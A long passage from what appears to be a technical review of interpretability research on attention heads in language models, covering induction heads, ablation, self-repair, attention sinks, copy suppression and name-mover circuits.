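GPT-2 medium is the clearest case of redundancy. Removing its top five heads raised its loss on the second copy only from 0.20 to 0.62 nats, so it could still copy well. Removing the whole community raised the loss to 11.70. The results for GPT-2 large and GPT-Neo are harder to interpret because removing random heads also did a lot of damage. In Pythia-2.8B, the community includes 43% of all heads, which is too many to say much about where induction happens.

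Five heads are also a smaller share of the heads in a larger model, about 3.5% in GPT-2 small but 0.7% in GPT-2 large, so more induction heads probably remain in the larger model after the ablation. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Pythia-2.8B lost 41.3% of its gain when Wang removed only 0.5% of its heads.

Redundancy can affect other parts of the circuit too. Wang divided the GPT-2 small community into the five induction heads, the main previous-token head (head 11 in layer 4) and the 24 other heads. Removing the previous-token head alone destroyed 1.9% of the gain, and removing the 24 others alone destroyed 13.5%. Removing all 25 destroyed 72.9%, far more than the sum of the two effects. Some of the 24 can presumably compensate for the previous-token head's removal, although Wang did not identify which.

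The effects of removing the five induction heads and removing the other 25 add up to 133.7%, more than the 94.7% from removing the whole community. We would expect this if many of the 25 supply information to the induction heads, because removing either group would then stop the same copying. Separate ablation effects therefore add up to more than the effect of removing everything together when components depend on each other, and to less when they can replace each other.

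*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* found that removing the head with the highest prefix-matching score from Llama-3.1-8B barely affected the model's ability to recognize patterns, but removing more than three heads effectively disabled that ability.

### Self-repair

In the simplest kind of redundancy, several heads do the same job in the intact model. In self-repair, later components change their behavior after an ablation and make up for part of the loss.

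The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, where three "name-mover" heads copy "Mary" to the output after the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how far the logit of "Mary" exceeded that of "John". Removing the three heads reduced this lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the combined contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also held the backup heads at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57.

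Gong and colleagues also proved that, in the intact model, a completely dormant backup head can look identical to an irrelevant head, even when researchers ablate each one. They therefore remove the main heads first and then look for heads whose ablation effects have grown.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model. The researchers removed one attention layer at a time while the model completed factual statements. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more to the correct answer than it had before the removal. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

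Earlier researchers suspected that backup heads develop because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a model. But McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout. They conjecture that training itself might occasionally break components and so favor models that can work without them.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

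self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In several model families, many heads in later layers showed some self-repair. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

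Part of this effect requires no backup at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by less and everything that remains counts for more. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, and no other component responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

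With an original logit of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets almost two fifths of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but caution that the figure is imprecise.

Another mechanism, distinct from backup heads, is that later components stop counteracting the removed head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after removing GPT-2 small's name-movers to two heads that normally suppress copying.

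It is less clear how much self-repair affects induction heads. Rushing and Nanda remark that previous-token and induction heads "don't seem to be self-repaired", but call this anecdotal. Gong and colleagues found some evidence of compensation. In eight models outside the GPT-2 family, they started with a set of induction heads and looked for others that became important once those were missing. In all eight, the heads they found explained more of the model's response than random heads did, and the model's next induction heads also mattered.

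These findings are compatible with Wang's. When several heads do the same job, removing some may hardly change the loss even if the others do not respond. Rushing and Nanda's definition of self-repair excludes this case. Wang reported losses rather than logits, so the results for GPT-2 medium do not show whether the remaining heads responded or continued as before. The same question applies to the heads that seemed to take over induction in some retrained Pythia models.

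### Early heads that later heads depend on

Researchers can also start from ablation and check whether it identifies the heads with high scores. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tried this with all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. Each prompt contained four common words and a period, then repeated the first three words, as in "lamp river stone cloud. lamp river stone", and the model had to supply "cloud". Huang zeroed one head at a time and measured how much the log-probability of the correct word fell.

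The table compares the five heads that had the largest effects with the five that Wang selected by their attention on repeated random tokens. The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.

| Method | Top five heads in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| Ablation effect on copying (Huang) | 0.0, 0.7, 1.3, 11.0, 0.10 |
| Attention to the induction target (Wang) | 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2, 7.10 |

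The lists have no heads in common, and three of Huang's five are in the first layer, where a head has no access to the information that induction requires. But removing one of the five had a much larger effect than removing a random head. Huang chose the five using 100 prompts and tested them on another 100. Removing one lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, making the correct word about a third less likely. The average was 0.029 nats for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind had as large an effect as the selected five.

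Early heads can have effects like this because many later heads use their output. In Redwood Research's tests, for example, the induction heads used a transformed copy of the current token. If a head like 0.7 supplies part of such a signal, removing it could weaken all five induction heads, whereas removing head 5.1 leaves the other four in place. McGrath and colleagues found a similar pattern in their larger model, where removing early attention layers had large total effects even though those layers had almost no direct effect on the logits.

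This explanation is plausible but untested, because Huang didn't trace what the five heads write. It can't apply to head 11.0, which is in the last layer and so has no later heads to use its output.

If a head supplies information to much of the model, removing it should also hurt performance on other tasks, so Huang tested the same heads on simple addition. Removing one of them lowered log-probability by about 0.273 nats on addition, only 0.139 nats less than on copying. This difference was not clearly larger than the difference for random heads (p = 0.078), and it shrank to 0.056 nats in a rerun with 500 examples per task (p = 0.274).

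The results for DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, were different. Three of its top five heads were again in the first layer, but removing one of the five worsened copying by 0.586 nats and addition by only about 0.094. So an early head can matter much more for copying than for another task, even though it cannot do induction itself. Huang does not claim that the selected heads "compute induction" in either model.

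### When the ablation is at fault

An ablation can also mislead when the researcher removes the wrong thing. Huang found such an error while checking existing code.

In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers. The model joins these into a list of 768 and multiplies it by an output matrix, so each of the 768 resulting numbers can depend on every head. To remove one head, researchers have to zero its 64 numbers before this multiplication. The faulty code zeroed 64 of the 768 numbers after it.

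Suppose two heads produce one number each, 3 and 5, and the output matrix turns these into their sum and difference, 8 and −2. Correctly removing the first head leaves 5 and −5, the second head's contribution. Zeroing the sum instead leaves 0 and −2, which removes only part of each head's contribution.

The faulty code still runs and produces a plausible ranking. But across the 144 heads, the ablation effects it measured had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two rankings had no top-five heads in common. In DistilGPT2 the correlation was 0.001. A disagreement between scores and ablations could therefore come from a single misplaced line of code. Huang's pipeline guards against this by checking, before each run, that the ablation changes only the intended head's numbers.

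A correctly performed ablation can still seem to have no effect if the researcher measures accuracy. GPT-2 small completed 99.5% of Huang's copying prompts correctly. If removing a head reduces the probability of "cloud" from 0.9 to 0.5, "cloud" is still the most likely word and accuracy doesn't change. On the addition problems, the model's accuracy was already 0%, so it could not fall. Log-probability can still change in both cases, so Huang used it to rank the heads.

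Zero ablation can also distort the result because, as Rushing and Nanda show, zeroing a head can change the length of the residual stream more than replacing its output with the average or with an output from another text. In the earlier example, if S/S′ is 1.06 instead of 1.02, the logit changes by 0.6 − 0.53 = +0.07, so removing a head that helped makes the correct token look more likely. Rushing and Nanda observed this with a last-layer head in Pythia-160m, where no other component could have compensated.

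Huang also used zero ablation and did not repeat the ranking with mean ablation. Some of the early heads' effect could therefore come from removing a constant signal that the rest of the model depends on, rather than information specific to the prompt.

### MLPs and neurons

The prefix-matching score covers only attention heads, but copying can also depend on MLPs. In eight small models, *Reading Without a Reader* compared zeroing the top induction head with zeroing the MLP in its layer. The table shows how much each ablation reduced the gain from copying. A negative value means the gain increased. The last column compares the effect of removing the top head with that of removing 24 random heads, in standard deviations.

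| Model | Gain when intact | Reduction without top head | Reduction without MLP | Top head compared with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 12.66 | 0.10 | 0.26 | −0.1 |
| GPT-2 small | 12.57 | −0.06 | 0.12 | −1.5 |
| GPT-2 medium | 12.63 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| OPT-125m | 12.25 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 9.6 |
| OPT-350m | 12.44 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Pythia-70m | 11.40 | 1.41 | 2.16 | 0.9 |
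| Pythia-160m | 17.68 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 4.2 |
| Pythia-410m | 12.36 | 0.09 | −0.27 | 2.1 |

Removing the MLP did more damage in five of the eight models. This does not mean that the MLP performs induction, because only attention heads can fetch a token from earlier in the text. In GPT-2 and OPT, the MLP may process the induction head's output. In Pythia, the heads and the MLP in a layer run in parallel, so the MLP must contribute in some other way, perhaps by preparing information for later layers.

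The comparison is also uneven, because an MLP is a much larger part of the model than one head. The study has no results for random MLPs, so it is difficult to say whether the damage was specific to the layer with the induction head. In most of the models, both effects were less than 3% of the gain, and redundancy could explain why neither ablation did much.

Wang tested individual neurons with closer controls, ranking those in GPT-2 small by how strongly their weights connect to the five induction heads. Removing the top 100 reduced the induction gain by less than 1%. Removing the top 1,000, or 2.7% of all neurons, reduced it by 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers. In Pythia-160m, removing the top 1,000 reduced the gain by 37.1%, compared with 5.1% for random neurons, though the model also became much worse at predicting ordinary text. Copying seems to depend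 on many neurons that each contribute very little, so both a head's score and its ablation effect leave out part of the mechanism.

### What a single-head result can support

A prefix-matching score measures where a head attends, so a small effect from removing that head does not show that the score was wrong. GPT-2 small's top-scoring head still attends to the right token even if the model can copy without it. To find out whether induction heads matter, researchers need to remove enough of them that the remaining heads cannot do the same work.

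A large effect does not confirm that a head performs induction. Removing the top head reduced the gain from copying by about three times as much in Pythia-70m as in OPT-125m. But removing random heads in Pythia-70m often did similar damage, whereas in OPT-125m removing the top head had a clearly larger effect than removing random ones. Even a head with such a distinct effect may influence the task through something other than induction, as function-vector heads can.

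Huang ranks causal claims by how much evidence they need. Showing that ablating a head has an effect beyond that of matched controls takes less evidence than showing that the effect is specific to one task, which in turn takes less than showing what the head computes. The evidence on the five heads from GPT-2 small supports only the first claim. Ablation alone cannot show what an induction head computes, but the head's attention pattern and copying score provide some evidence of it.

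Attention and other measures that take little compute also need testing. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) uses them to propose a circuit, and accepts it only if removing the whole group of heads does more damage than removing matched random heads. Groups of heads that were active together passed this test in two ordinary models with about a billion parameters. In OLMoE-1B-7B, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs, the grouping was statistically much stronger than chance, yet removing the heads improved the model's predictions.

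## What made the attention pattern trustworthy

When researchers remove enough heads with the induction pattern, models become much worse at copying. Six features of these heads explain why their attention patterns predicted that effect well, and only one of the six is visible in the patterns.

| Feature | How researchers can check it |
|---|---|
| The head attends where its description predicts, whatever the tokens are | Attention pattern on random text |
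| The head raises the logit of the token it attends to | Weights, or the head's output when the model runs |
| The attended position supplies a vector long enough to matter | Lengths of the value vectors when the model runs |
| That vector mainly represents the token at that position | Weights give a partial answer, intervention a better one |
| The head's output reaches the logits directly | Weights suggest it, intervention confirms it |
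| The test measures the behavior that the pattern describes | Only intervention, on a suitable task |

Elhage and colleagues argued that in attention-only models, a head that acts alone is straightforward to interpret from its attention, but interpretation becomes harder when heads use one another's output. Many heads have only some of these six features, and their patterns can be misleading.

### A prediction that random text can test

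Elhage and colleagues warned that attention on one well-known paragraph couldn't show how the heads behave in general. Their account of the mechanism predicts which position an induction head should attend to from every token in the second copy of any repeated text, so they could test it on repeated sequences of random tokens.

The prediction also holds for tokens that are not text. SpiritLM is a version of Llama-2-7B that processes text and speech, with short units of sound as its speech tokens. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* measured prefix matching on random text tokens, random speech tokens and a mixture of the two. The distribution of high-scoring heads was similar in all three cases, although the scores varied in strength.

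Unlike induction heads, the skip-trigram heads in one-layer models have no short rule that predicts their attention on arbitrary tokens, because it depends on associations learned for particular tokens. They can still look like induction heads on ordinary text, and a researcher who describes one from its attention on a few sentences has no easy way to check the description.

### Similar attention, opposite effect

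Olsson and colleagues did not explain the few heads in their models with more than 16 layers that match prefixes but have negative copying scores, which they called "anti-copying prefix-search" heads. The best explanation so far comes from a much smaller model. *Copy Suppression* examined head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, or head 10.7, which lowers the logits of tokens that the model is about to copy. Given "All's fair in love and", it works as follows:

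1. Earlier layers predict "love", which has already appeared in the text.
2. At "and", the head's query represents this prediction. It matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
3. The head's OV circuit lowers the logit of "love", which makes other continuations, such as "war", more likely.

This mechanism can produce the same attention pattern as induction. In the earlier sequence "Mr D urs ley saw Mr D urs", the residual stream at the second "urs" should already contain a prediction of "ley" by layer 10, because the five strongest induction heads in GPT-2 small are in layers 5 to 7. Head 10.7 should then attend to the earlier "ley", as an induction head does, and lower the logit for "ley". The head could get a high prefix-matching score without comparing any prefixes.

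The measurements fit this explanation. *Copy Suppression* scored heads in several models on how much they suppressed the correct token in repeated random sequences, and on how much they suppressed names in sentences about two people. Among heads that did both, the two scores were strongly correlated, and head 10.7 had the highest score on each. The paper calls the behavior on random sequences "anti-induction", but *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) uses that term for attention to the earlier copy of the current token, which duplicate-token heads do without any suppression.

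The difference is visible in head 10.7's weights but not in its attention pattern. The researchers calculated the head's OV table after applying the model's first MLP to the token embeddings. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, attending to a token put that token among the ten whose logits fell most. They also tested the QK circuit with queries that represented a predicted token. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the best-matching key was the one for that token. The match was much weaker when the query represented the current token, so the head responds to what the model is predicting and doesn't simply match repeated tokens.

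To find out how much of the head's behavior this explains, the researchers removed everything else it does. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at the current position, and replaced the rest with averages. From each of those tokens, they kept only the part of the output that lowered the token's own logit. They then compared the model's predictions with the originals using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical:

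share explained = 1 − (divergence with the restricted head) / (divergence without the head's direct effect)

If the two divergences were 0.02 and 0.10, for example, the share would be 80%. On ordinary web text, it was actually 76.9%. Restricting only where the head draws its information from gave 95.2%, and restricting only what it writes gave 81.1%. Most of the unexplained behavior therefore concerns what the head writes.

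This is a thorough account of one head, but it doesn't establish what the heads in Anthropic's larger models do. *Copy Suppression* found heads with similar behavior in GPT-2 medium and, more weakly, in Pythia, but didn't work out their mechanism in the same detail.

Head 10.7 appears to be useful to the model even though it opposes copying. Removing its direct effect changed GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident in its predictions. Ablation on ordinary text could therefore show that an induction head and head 10.7 both reduce the loss, even though they have opposite effects on the copied token.

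### How much the attention moves

Value-weighted attention, which multiplies each attention weight by the length of the position's value vector, shows when a head takes very little from a position it attends to. Suppose an induction head can attend to only two positions: START, whose value vector has length 0.2, and "ley", whose value vector has length 2.

| Current token | Attention to START | Attention to "ley" | Value-weighted, START | Value-weighted, "ley" |
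|---|---|---|---|---|
| saw (no earlier match) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| urs (earlier match) | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 1.80 |

At "saw", START gets nine times as much attention as "ley" but contributes slightly less to the head's output. At "urs", nearly all of the head's output comes from "ley", which is consistent with the raw attention.

Value-weighted attention can still mislead when value vectors point in opposite directions. If a head gives a weight of 0.75 to a vector of length 1 and a weight of 0.25 to an opposite vector of length 3, each has a value-weighted attention of 0.75, but they cancel, so the head's output is zero.

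Cancellation matters less when nearly all the attention is on one position. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, proved a limit for this case. Suppose one position gets at least 1 − ε of the attention, the head's output has length at most δ, and no position supplies a vector longer than V. Then

length of the vector at the favored position ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

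With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and V = 2, the vector's length can be at most 0.21, because the other positions together contribute at most εV, which is too little to cancel a longer vector.

Attention sinks are positions that attract a large share of attention from many others. In language models, the sink is usually the first token. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* counted the heads that gave the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average. On ordinary text, 77% of heads in GPT2-XL and 99% in LLaMA3-8B did so. On random tokens, the figures were still 70% and 91%. An attention pattern can therefore pass the random-token test even if it moves very little information.

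The same paper offers evidence that sinks form because attention weights must sum to 1. Models of up to a billion parameters developed no sinks when trained with a form of attention that drops this requirement.

The value vectors at these sinks are short in many models. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) measured the length of the first token's value vector relative to a typical one in the same head. The median ratio was between 0.05 and 0.30 across the models it examined.

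Ablation mostly supports the view that heads with strong sinks contribute little. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removed single heads from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects. Removing heads that attended strongly to the first token consistently had little effect. This evidence is limited, because models can often lose a single useful head without much harm, and a head that is inactive on MMLU may be active on other tasks.

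*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) found a head that behaved as a sink on Wikipedia text but was active on code samples from GitHub. Zeroing the head made the model's predictions much worse on GitHub but hardly affected them on Wikipedia. Its attention on Wikipedia was therefore a fair guide to what it did there, but not to whether the model needed it on other text.

The choice of measure matters too. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) compared several measures for finding heads that do nothing, including the length of the first token's value vector and the length of the head's output, and they selected different sets of heads.

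Some sinks do supply substantial information. Fesser and colleagues found two groups of sinks in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. In one group, the sink's value vector was less than a fifth of the usual length. In the other, the value vector had a normal length, and the head added almost the same vector to every position. Both groups produce the same vertical stripe in a plot of the attention pattern.

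Zeroing the sink's value vector had little effect in the group with short vectors, but it changed the model's representation of the image in the group with vectors of normal length. Blocking attention to a sink with a short vector was disruptive, presumably because the attention then went to positions with longer vectors. Attention to the sink was therefore important in these heads, even though the sink supplied very little.

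Induction heads mostly avoid this problem when they find a match, because their target is usually an ordinary token. In BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues found that vector lengths typically varied between 0.78 and 1.22 times the average, and that the short vectors tended to belong to special markers, punctuation and very common words. A word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector but only 0.06 with its attention weight. Olsson and colleagues left the most common tokens out of their random sequences, so attention to an induction target is probably a reasonable guide to how much the head takes from it. BERT is a different type of model, though, so these exact figures may not carry over.

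### What the attended position contains

Even a value vector with a large norm may carry information about a token other than the one at its position. In the worked example, the residual stream at "ley" also represents the preceding token, "urs", so the attention pattern cannot show which of the two the head copies.

In Redwood Research's model, the induction heads kept 90% of their effect when their values depended only on the attended token's embedding. For those heads, a reader could safely treat attention to a position as attention to the token there.

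In an experiment separate from the one with Hapax, Şahin and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss that discouraged prefix matching. At two strengths of the penalty, the prefix-matching scores fell but the models still learned to repeat random sequences, so it would be a mistake to infer from the lower scores that they couldn't. In one example from the paper, the model attends to positions one away from the usual targets and gets the information it needs there.

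Suppose the text is A B C ... A, and an earlier previous-token head has written the identity of B at the position of C. A later head could then attend from the second A to C and copy B. Someone looking at the attention pattern would expect the model to predict C, and the prefix-matching score would be close to zero even if the model copied perfectly.

Deeper models have more opportunity to move information this way. Concept heads, for example, rely on earlier layers to collect a word's meaning at its last token. Multiplying the weights can show which directions a head can read, but in a model with many layers and MLPs it is hard to tell what those directions contain. A better test is to replace the information at the attended position while leaving the head's attention pattern unchanged, as Redwood Research did.

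### The route to the logits

A clear attention pattern can reveal very little about what a head is for. Previous-token heads, for example, have a simple pattern that holds for any tokens, but they matter because they change where another head attends, through K-composition. Elhage and colleagues warn that anyone who overlooked K-composition would "totally misunderstand" the role of these heads.

Fittschen and colleagues measured this dependence in one trained model. They traced 53% of an induction head's key to one previous-token head and 35% to another. When they zeroed both previous-token heads, the induction head's prefix-matching score fell from 0.70 to 0.01. They could not have predicted such a large effect from the previous-token heads' own patterns.

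An induction head's function is easier to infer because its output can change the logits directly. The translation head, which has a low copying score, may be an exception.

*Copy Suppression* ablated the direct and indirect paths of head 10.7 separately to test how the head affected the loss. Most of the head's effect came from the direct path. Up to half of the indirect effect passed through head 11.10, which also suppresses copying. Direct logit attribution alone would not have shown what share of the total effect was direct.

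### The behavior under test

The induction pattern describes how a head copies something that appeared earlier, so a fair test has to involve copying. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) used synthetic token sequences that models had to learn from the context. Zeroing all the induction heads reduced performance to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads had little or no effect.

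Yin and Steinhardt found that ablating induction heads in larger models had little effect on few-shot tasks when they left the function-vector heads in place. This does not conflict with what the induction heads' attention pattern suggests, because few-shot tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt are a poor test of that pattern.

A narrow test can also make a head look harmful. Researchers first noticed head 10.7 on sentences that end with one of two names, and called it a "negative" head because it works against the correct name. *Copy Suppression* then looked at ordinary web text, sampling from the 5% of predictions where the head reduced the loss most. In 80% of the sample, the head was suppressing a copied token. One such text mentions "Adobe users" who "picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords". After the second "Adobe", the head helps by making another "Adobe" less likely. The results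 on names were correct, but in those sentences the token that the model was about to copy happened to be the right answer.

### Is the agreement built in?

Researchers often choose induction heads by their behavior on repeated text and then test them on repeated text, so a critic could say the scores and the ablations agree because both measure the same thing.

Some experiments can fairly be criticized for selecting and testing heads on the same kind of data. Wang selected heads by their attention on repeated random tokens, then measured the effect of removing them on another repeated random sequence. Such a test cannot show that the heads matter for ordinary text. The problem is worse if researchers also select heads by their copying score. That score already measures how much a head directly raises the correct token's logit, so removing the head is almost certain to lower that logit unless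 other parts of the model compensate.

The ablation test can fail more easily when heads are selected by attention alone. Head 10.7 should attend to the same target as an induction head, but removing it would strengthen copying. If most heads with the induction pattern had worked that way, the ablations would have contradicted the scores.

Olsson and colleagues also scored heads on random tokens but measured the effects of ablation on ordinary text. In the small models they ablated every head, whatever its score, and so found one that mattered without being an induction head. The two tests are related, because ordinary text repeats names and phrases, but a head that repeats random sequences could still have been unimportant for ordinary text.

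*Interpretability in the Wild* first identified two induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9, while tracing the circuit GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences about two people. The researchers then measured attention on repeated random tokens, and both heads ranked in the top five. The sentences also contain repetition, since one of the names appears twice, but the researchers had not used random tokens to choose the heads.

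The weights can be checked without selecting heads by their behavior. Olsson and colleagues found that the prefix-matching score agreed with the trace of the matching matrix, and Elhage and colleagues found positive eigenvalues where their mechanism required them. Fittschen and colleagues set the weights of four heads according to the mechanism, and before any training, the heads had prefix-matching scores of 0.77, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.74.

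That experiment shows that the mechanism is enough to produce the pattern, although it takes ablation to show that a trained model relies on such heads. Together with the tests on ordinary text, the experiment makes it unlikely that the agreement merely reflects how researchers chose the heads. The criticism is stronger against a claim to have found all the heads that copy. A search based on repeated random tokens will favor heads that copy one token at a time from the expected position, and can miss heads that copy whole words or read a token's identity from the position next to it.

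## Do the same features hold for other kinds of head?

Most other closely studied heads lack at least one of the features that made induction heads' attention patterns reliable. Name-mover heads in GPT-2 small come closest to having them all, but their circuit also contains heads whose patterns are misleading, including two induction heads.

### Finding the heads behind "Mary"

*Interpretability in the Wild* traced how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A simple rule gives the right answer, "Mary": discard any name that appears twice and output the one that is left. The researchers measured the model's preference as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model favored the right name 99.3% of the time.

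They worked backwards from the logits using a method called path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output and lets every later component respond, so it doesn't reveal which of them passed the effect on. Path patching restricts the change to one route. For example, it can test whether a head influences the queries of the name-mover heads:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save every head's output from both.
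2. Run the original sentence again. Hold every head at its original output, but give the head under test its output from the other version. Let the MLPs respond as usual.
3. Record the queries that the name-mover heads would compute in this run.
4. Run the original sentence once more, inserting only those queries and letting everything after them respond.
5. Measure how much the logit difference falls.

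The other heads cannot respond in step 2, so any effect must have reached the queries without passing through another head.

### Name movers and their opposites

The researchers patched the direct path from each head to the logits and found three heads that push the output toward "Mary" (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) and two that push it away (10.7 and 11.10).

The three heads that favor "Mary" are the name-mover heads. At the end of the sentence, they give "Mary" 0.59 of their attention on average. To check what they write, the researchers took the residual stream at a name, applied each head's OV circuit and the unembedding matrix, and looked for the same name among the five highest logits. All three heads passed this test for more than 95% of names, compared with less than 20% for an average head. On individual sentences, the more a head attended to a name, the more its output favored that name (a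 correlation above 0.81).

As with induction heads, someone looking at the attention pattern of these heads could correctly guess what they do, which is copy "Mary" to the output. The pattern does not explain why they copy "Mary" rather than "John".

The two opposing heads, which the researchers call negative name movers, attend to names in the same way. But when the researchers reversed the sign of the OV circuit, these heads passed the copying test 98% of the time, so their output lowers the name's logit. Someone looking only at the attention pattern would have identified the right token but wrongly concluded that the heads raise its logit. *Copy Suppression* later found that head 10.7 lowers the logits of copied tokens in general.

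### Heads that steer other heads

Path patching into the name movers' queries identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. From the end of the sentence, they attend mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. They make the model less likely to answer "John", though one could easily conclude the opposite from their attention pattern. When the researchers patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The researchers called the four heads S-inhibition heads because they steer attention away from the subject of the sentence.

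To find out what these heads write, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with those from altered sentences. Some alterations changed which name appeared twice, and others changed whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. The table gives the resulting logit difference, which is negative when "John" has the higher logit.

| Information about the repeated name | Original position | Opposite position |
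|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Both kinds of information matter, but position matters more. Changing the position alone was enough to make the model prefer the wrong name.

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and read the position of the first "John", which earlier heads have stored there. The attention weight therefore correctly shows where the S-inhibition heads read, but not what information they read.

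### Induction heads that do not copy

Two kinds of earlier head supply the position. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John".

On the usual account, an induction head at the second "John" should raise the logit of "went". It may well do so, but that would affect only the prediction of the word right after that "John". The model predicts "Mary" several words later, and these heads affect that prediction through the information they wrote to the residual stream.

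The researchers tested this by patching the induction and duplicate-token heads together. Patching in outputs from sentences with the opposite position had at least 88% as much effect as patching the S-inhibition heads, while outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% as much. The heads evidently contribute information about the repeated name's position rather than its identity.

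It is unclear how the induction heads encode this. The S-inhibition heads seem to pass on a relative position, because outputs taken from sentences with a longer opening worked just as well when the two mentions were the same distance apart.

Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads by both scores, but the scores would have led to the wrong account of this task. Two of the features are missing here. Their relevant output does not go directly to the logits, and the task does not measure the behavior that their attention pattern describes.

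The same experiments help answer the earlier question of whether GPT-2 small's induction heads rely on previous-token heads or on pointer arithmetic. Path patching into the induction heads' keys identified two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, while patching into the induction heads' queries had no significant effect. The two induction heads therefore seem to rely on previous-token heads, at least on these sentences.

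Other heads in the circuit had less distinct patterns. Head 0.10 attends to the earlier mention of a repeated name but does not stand out as a duplicate-token head on random tokens, so a search using random text would miss it. Head 5.9 attends to the word after the first "John" but also to words before it. In the circuit without the two negative heads, removing 5.9 lowered the logit difference from 4.07 to 3.33. An indistinct pattern is therefore weak evidence that a head is unimportant.

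The whole circuit has 26 heads. It kept 87% of the original logit difference when the researchers replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with that head's average output. The account is still incomplete, because they found combinations of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

It did predict a new kind of mistake, however. If the model identifies the right name by ruling out the repeated one, a second mention of "Mary" should confuse it. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra mention was of "John" instead, the share was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

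### Successor heads

A successor head attends to "Monday" and raises the logit of "Tuesday". Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, defined these heads by their output alone. The researchers passed tokens from eight kinds of ordered sequence, including numbers, days, months and letters, through the model's first MLP, the head's OV circuit and the unembedding matrix. A head succeeded on a token if the next item got a higher logit than any other item in the sequence, and it counted as a successor head if it succeeded on more than half of the tokens.

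With this test, they found successor heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They found none in some models, including GPT-2 Large.

The attention pattern is useful only alongside the OV circuit. A head that attends to "Monday" could copy it, suppress it or promote "Tuesday", and the attention pattern would look the same in all three cases. The OV weights show which of these the head does. They also show that it attends to the right place for that function, even where a reader expecting a copying head would probably count the attention as an error.

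Gould and colleagues then tested the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B on 128 passages from the model's training data. They replaced the head's direct contribution to the logits with its average and recorded where the loss increased. Succession accounted for 38% of the benefit the head normally provides. For instance, the head helped predict "15" after "14- and". When they measured only the head's effects through later components, succession accounted for about 6% of the benefit, so the head seems to increment tokens mainly by writing directly to the logits.

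They also collected 64 passages in which the next token was the next number or letter in a list. In all 64, removing this head's direct effect lowered the correct token's logit more than removing any other head's, an unusually consistent result for a single head.

But the head also does things you would not predict from its successor score. It helps with acronyms, such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (", and it sometimes copies a token or favors a number larger than the number it attends to. About 29% of its benefit fit none of these categories. The categories are approximate because Gould and colleagues assigned them based on where the head attended and what the correct token was. They counted a case as succession if any of the five most attended tokens came just before the correct one in a sequence, even if the head had not used that token.

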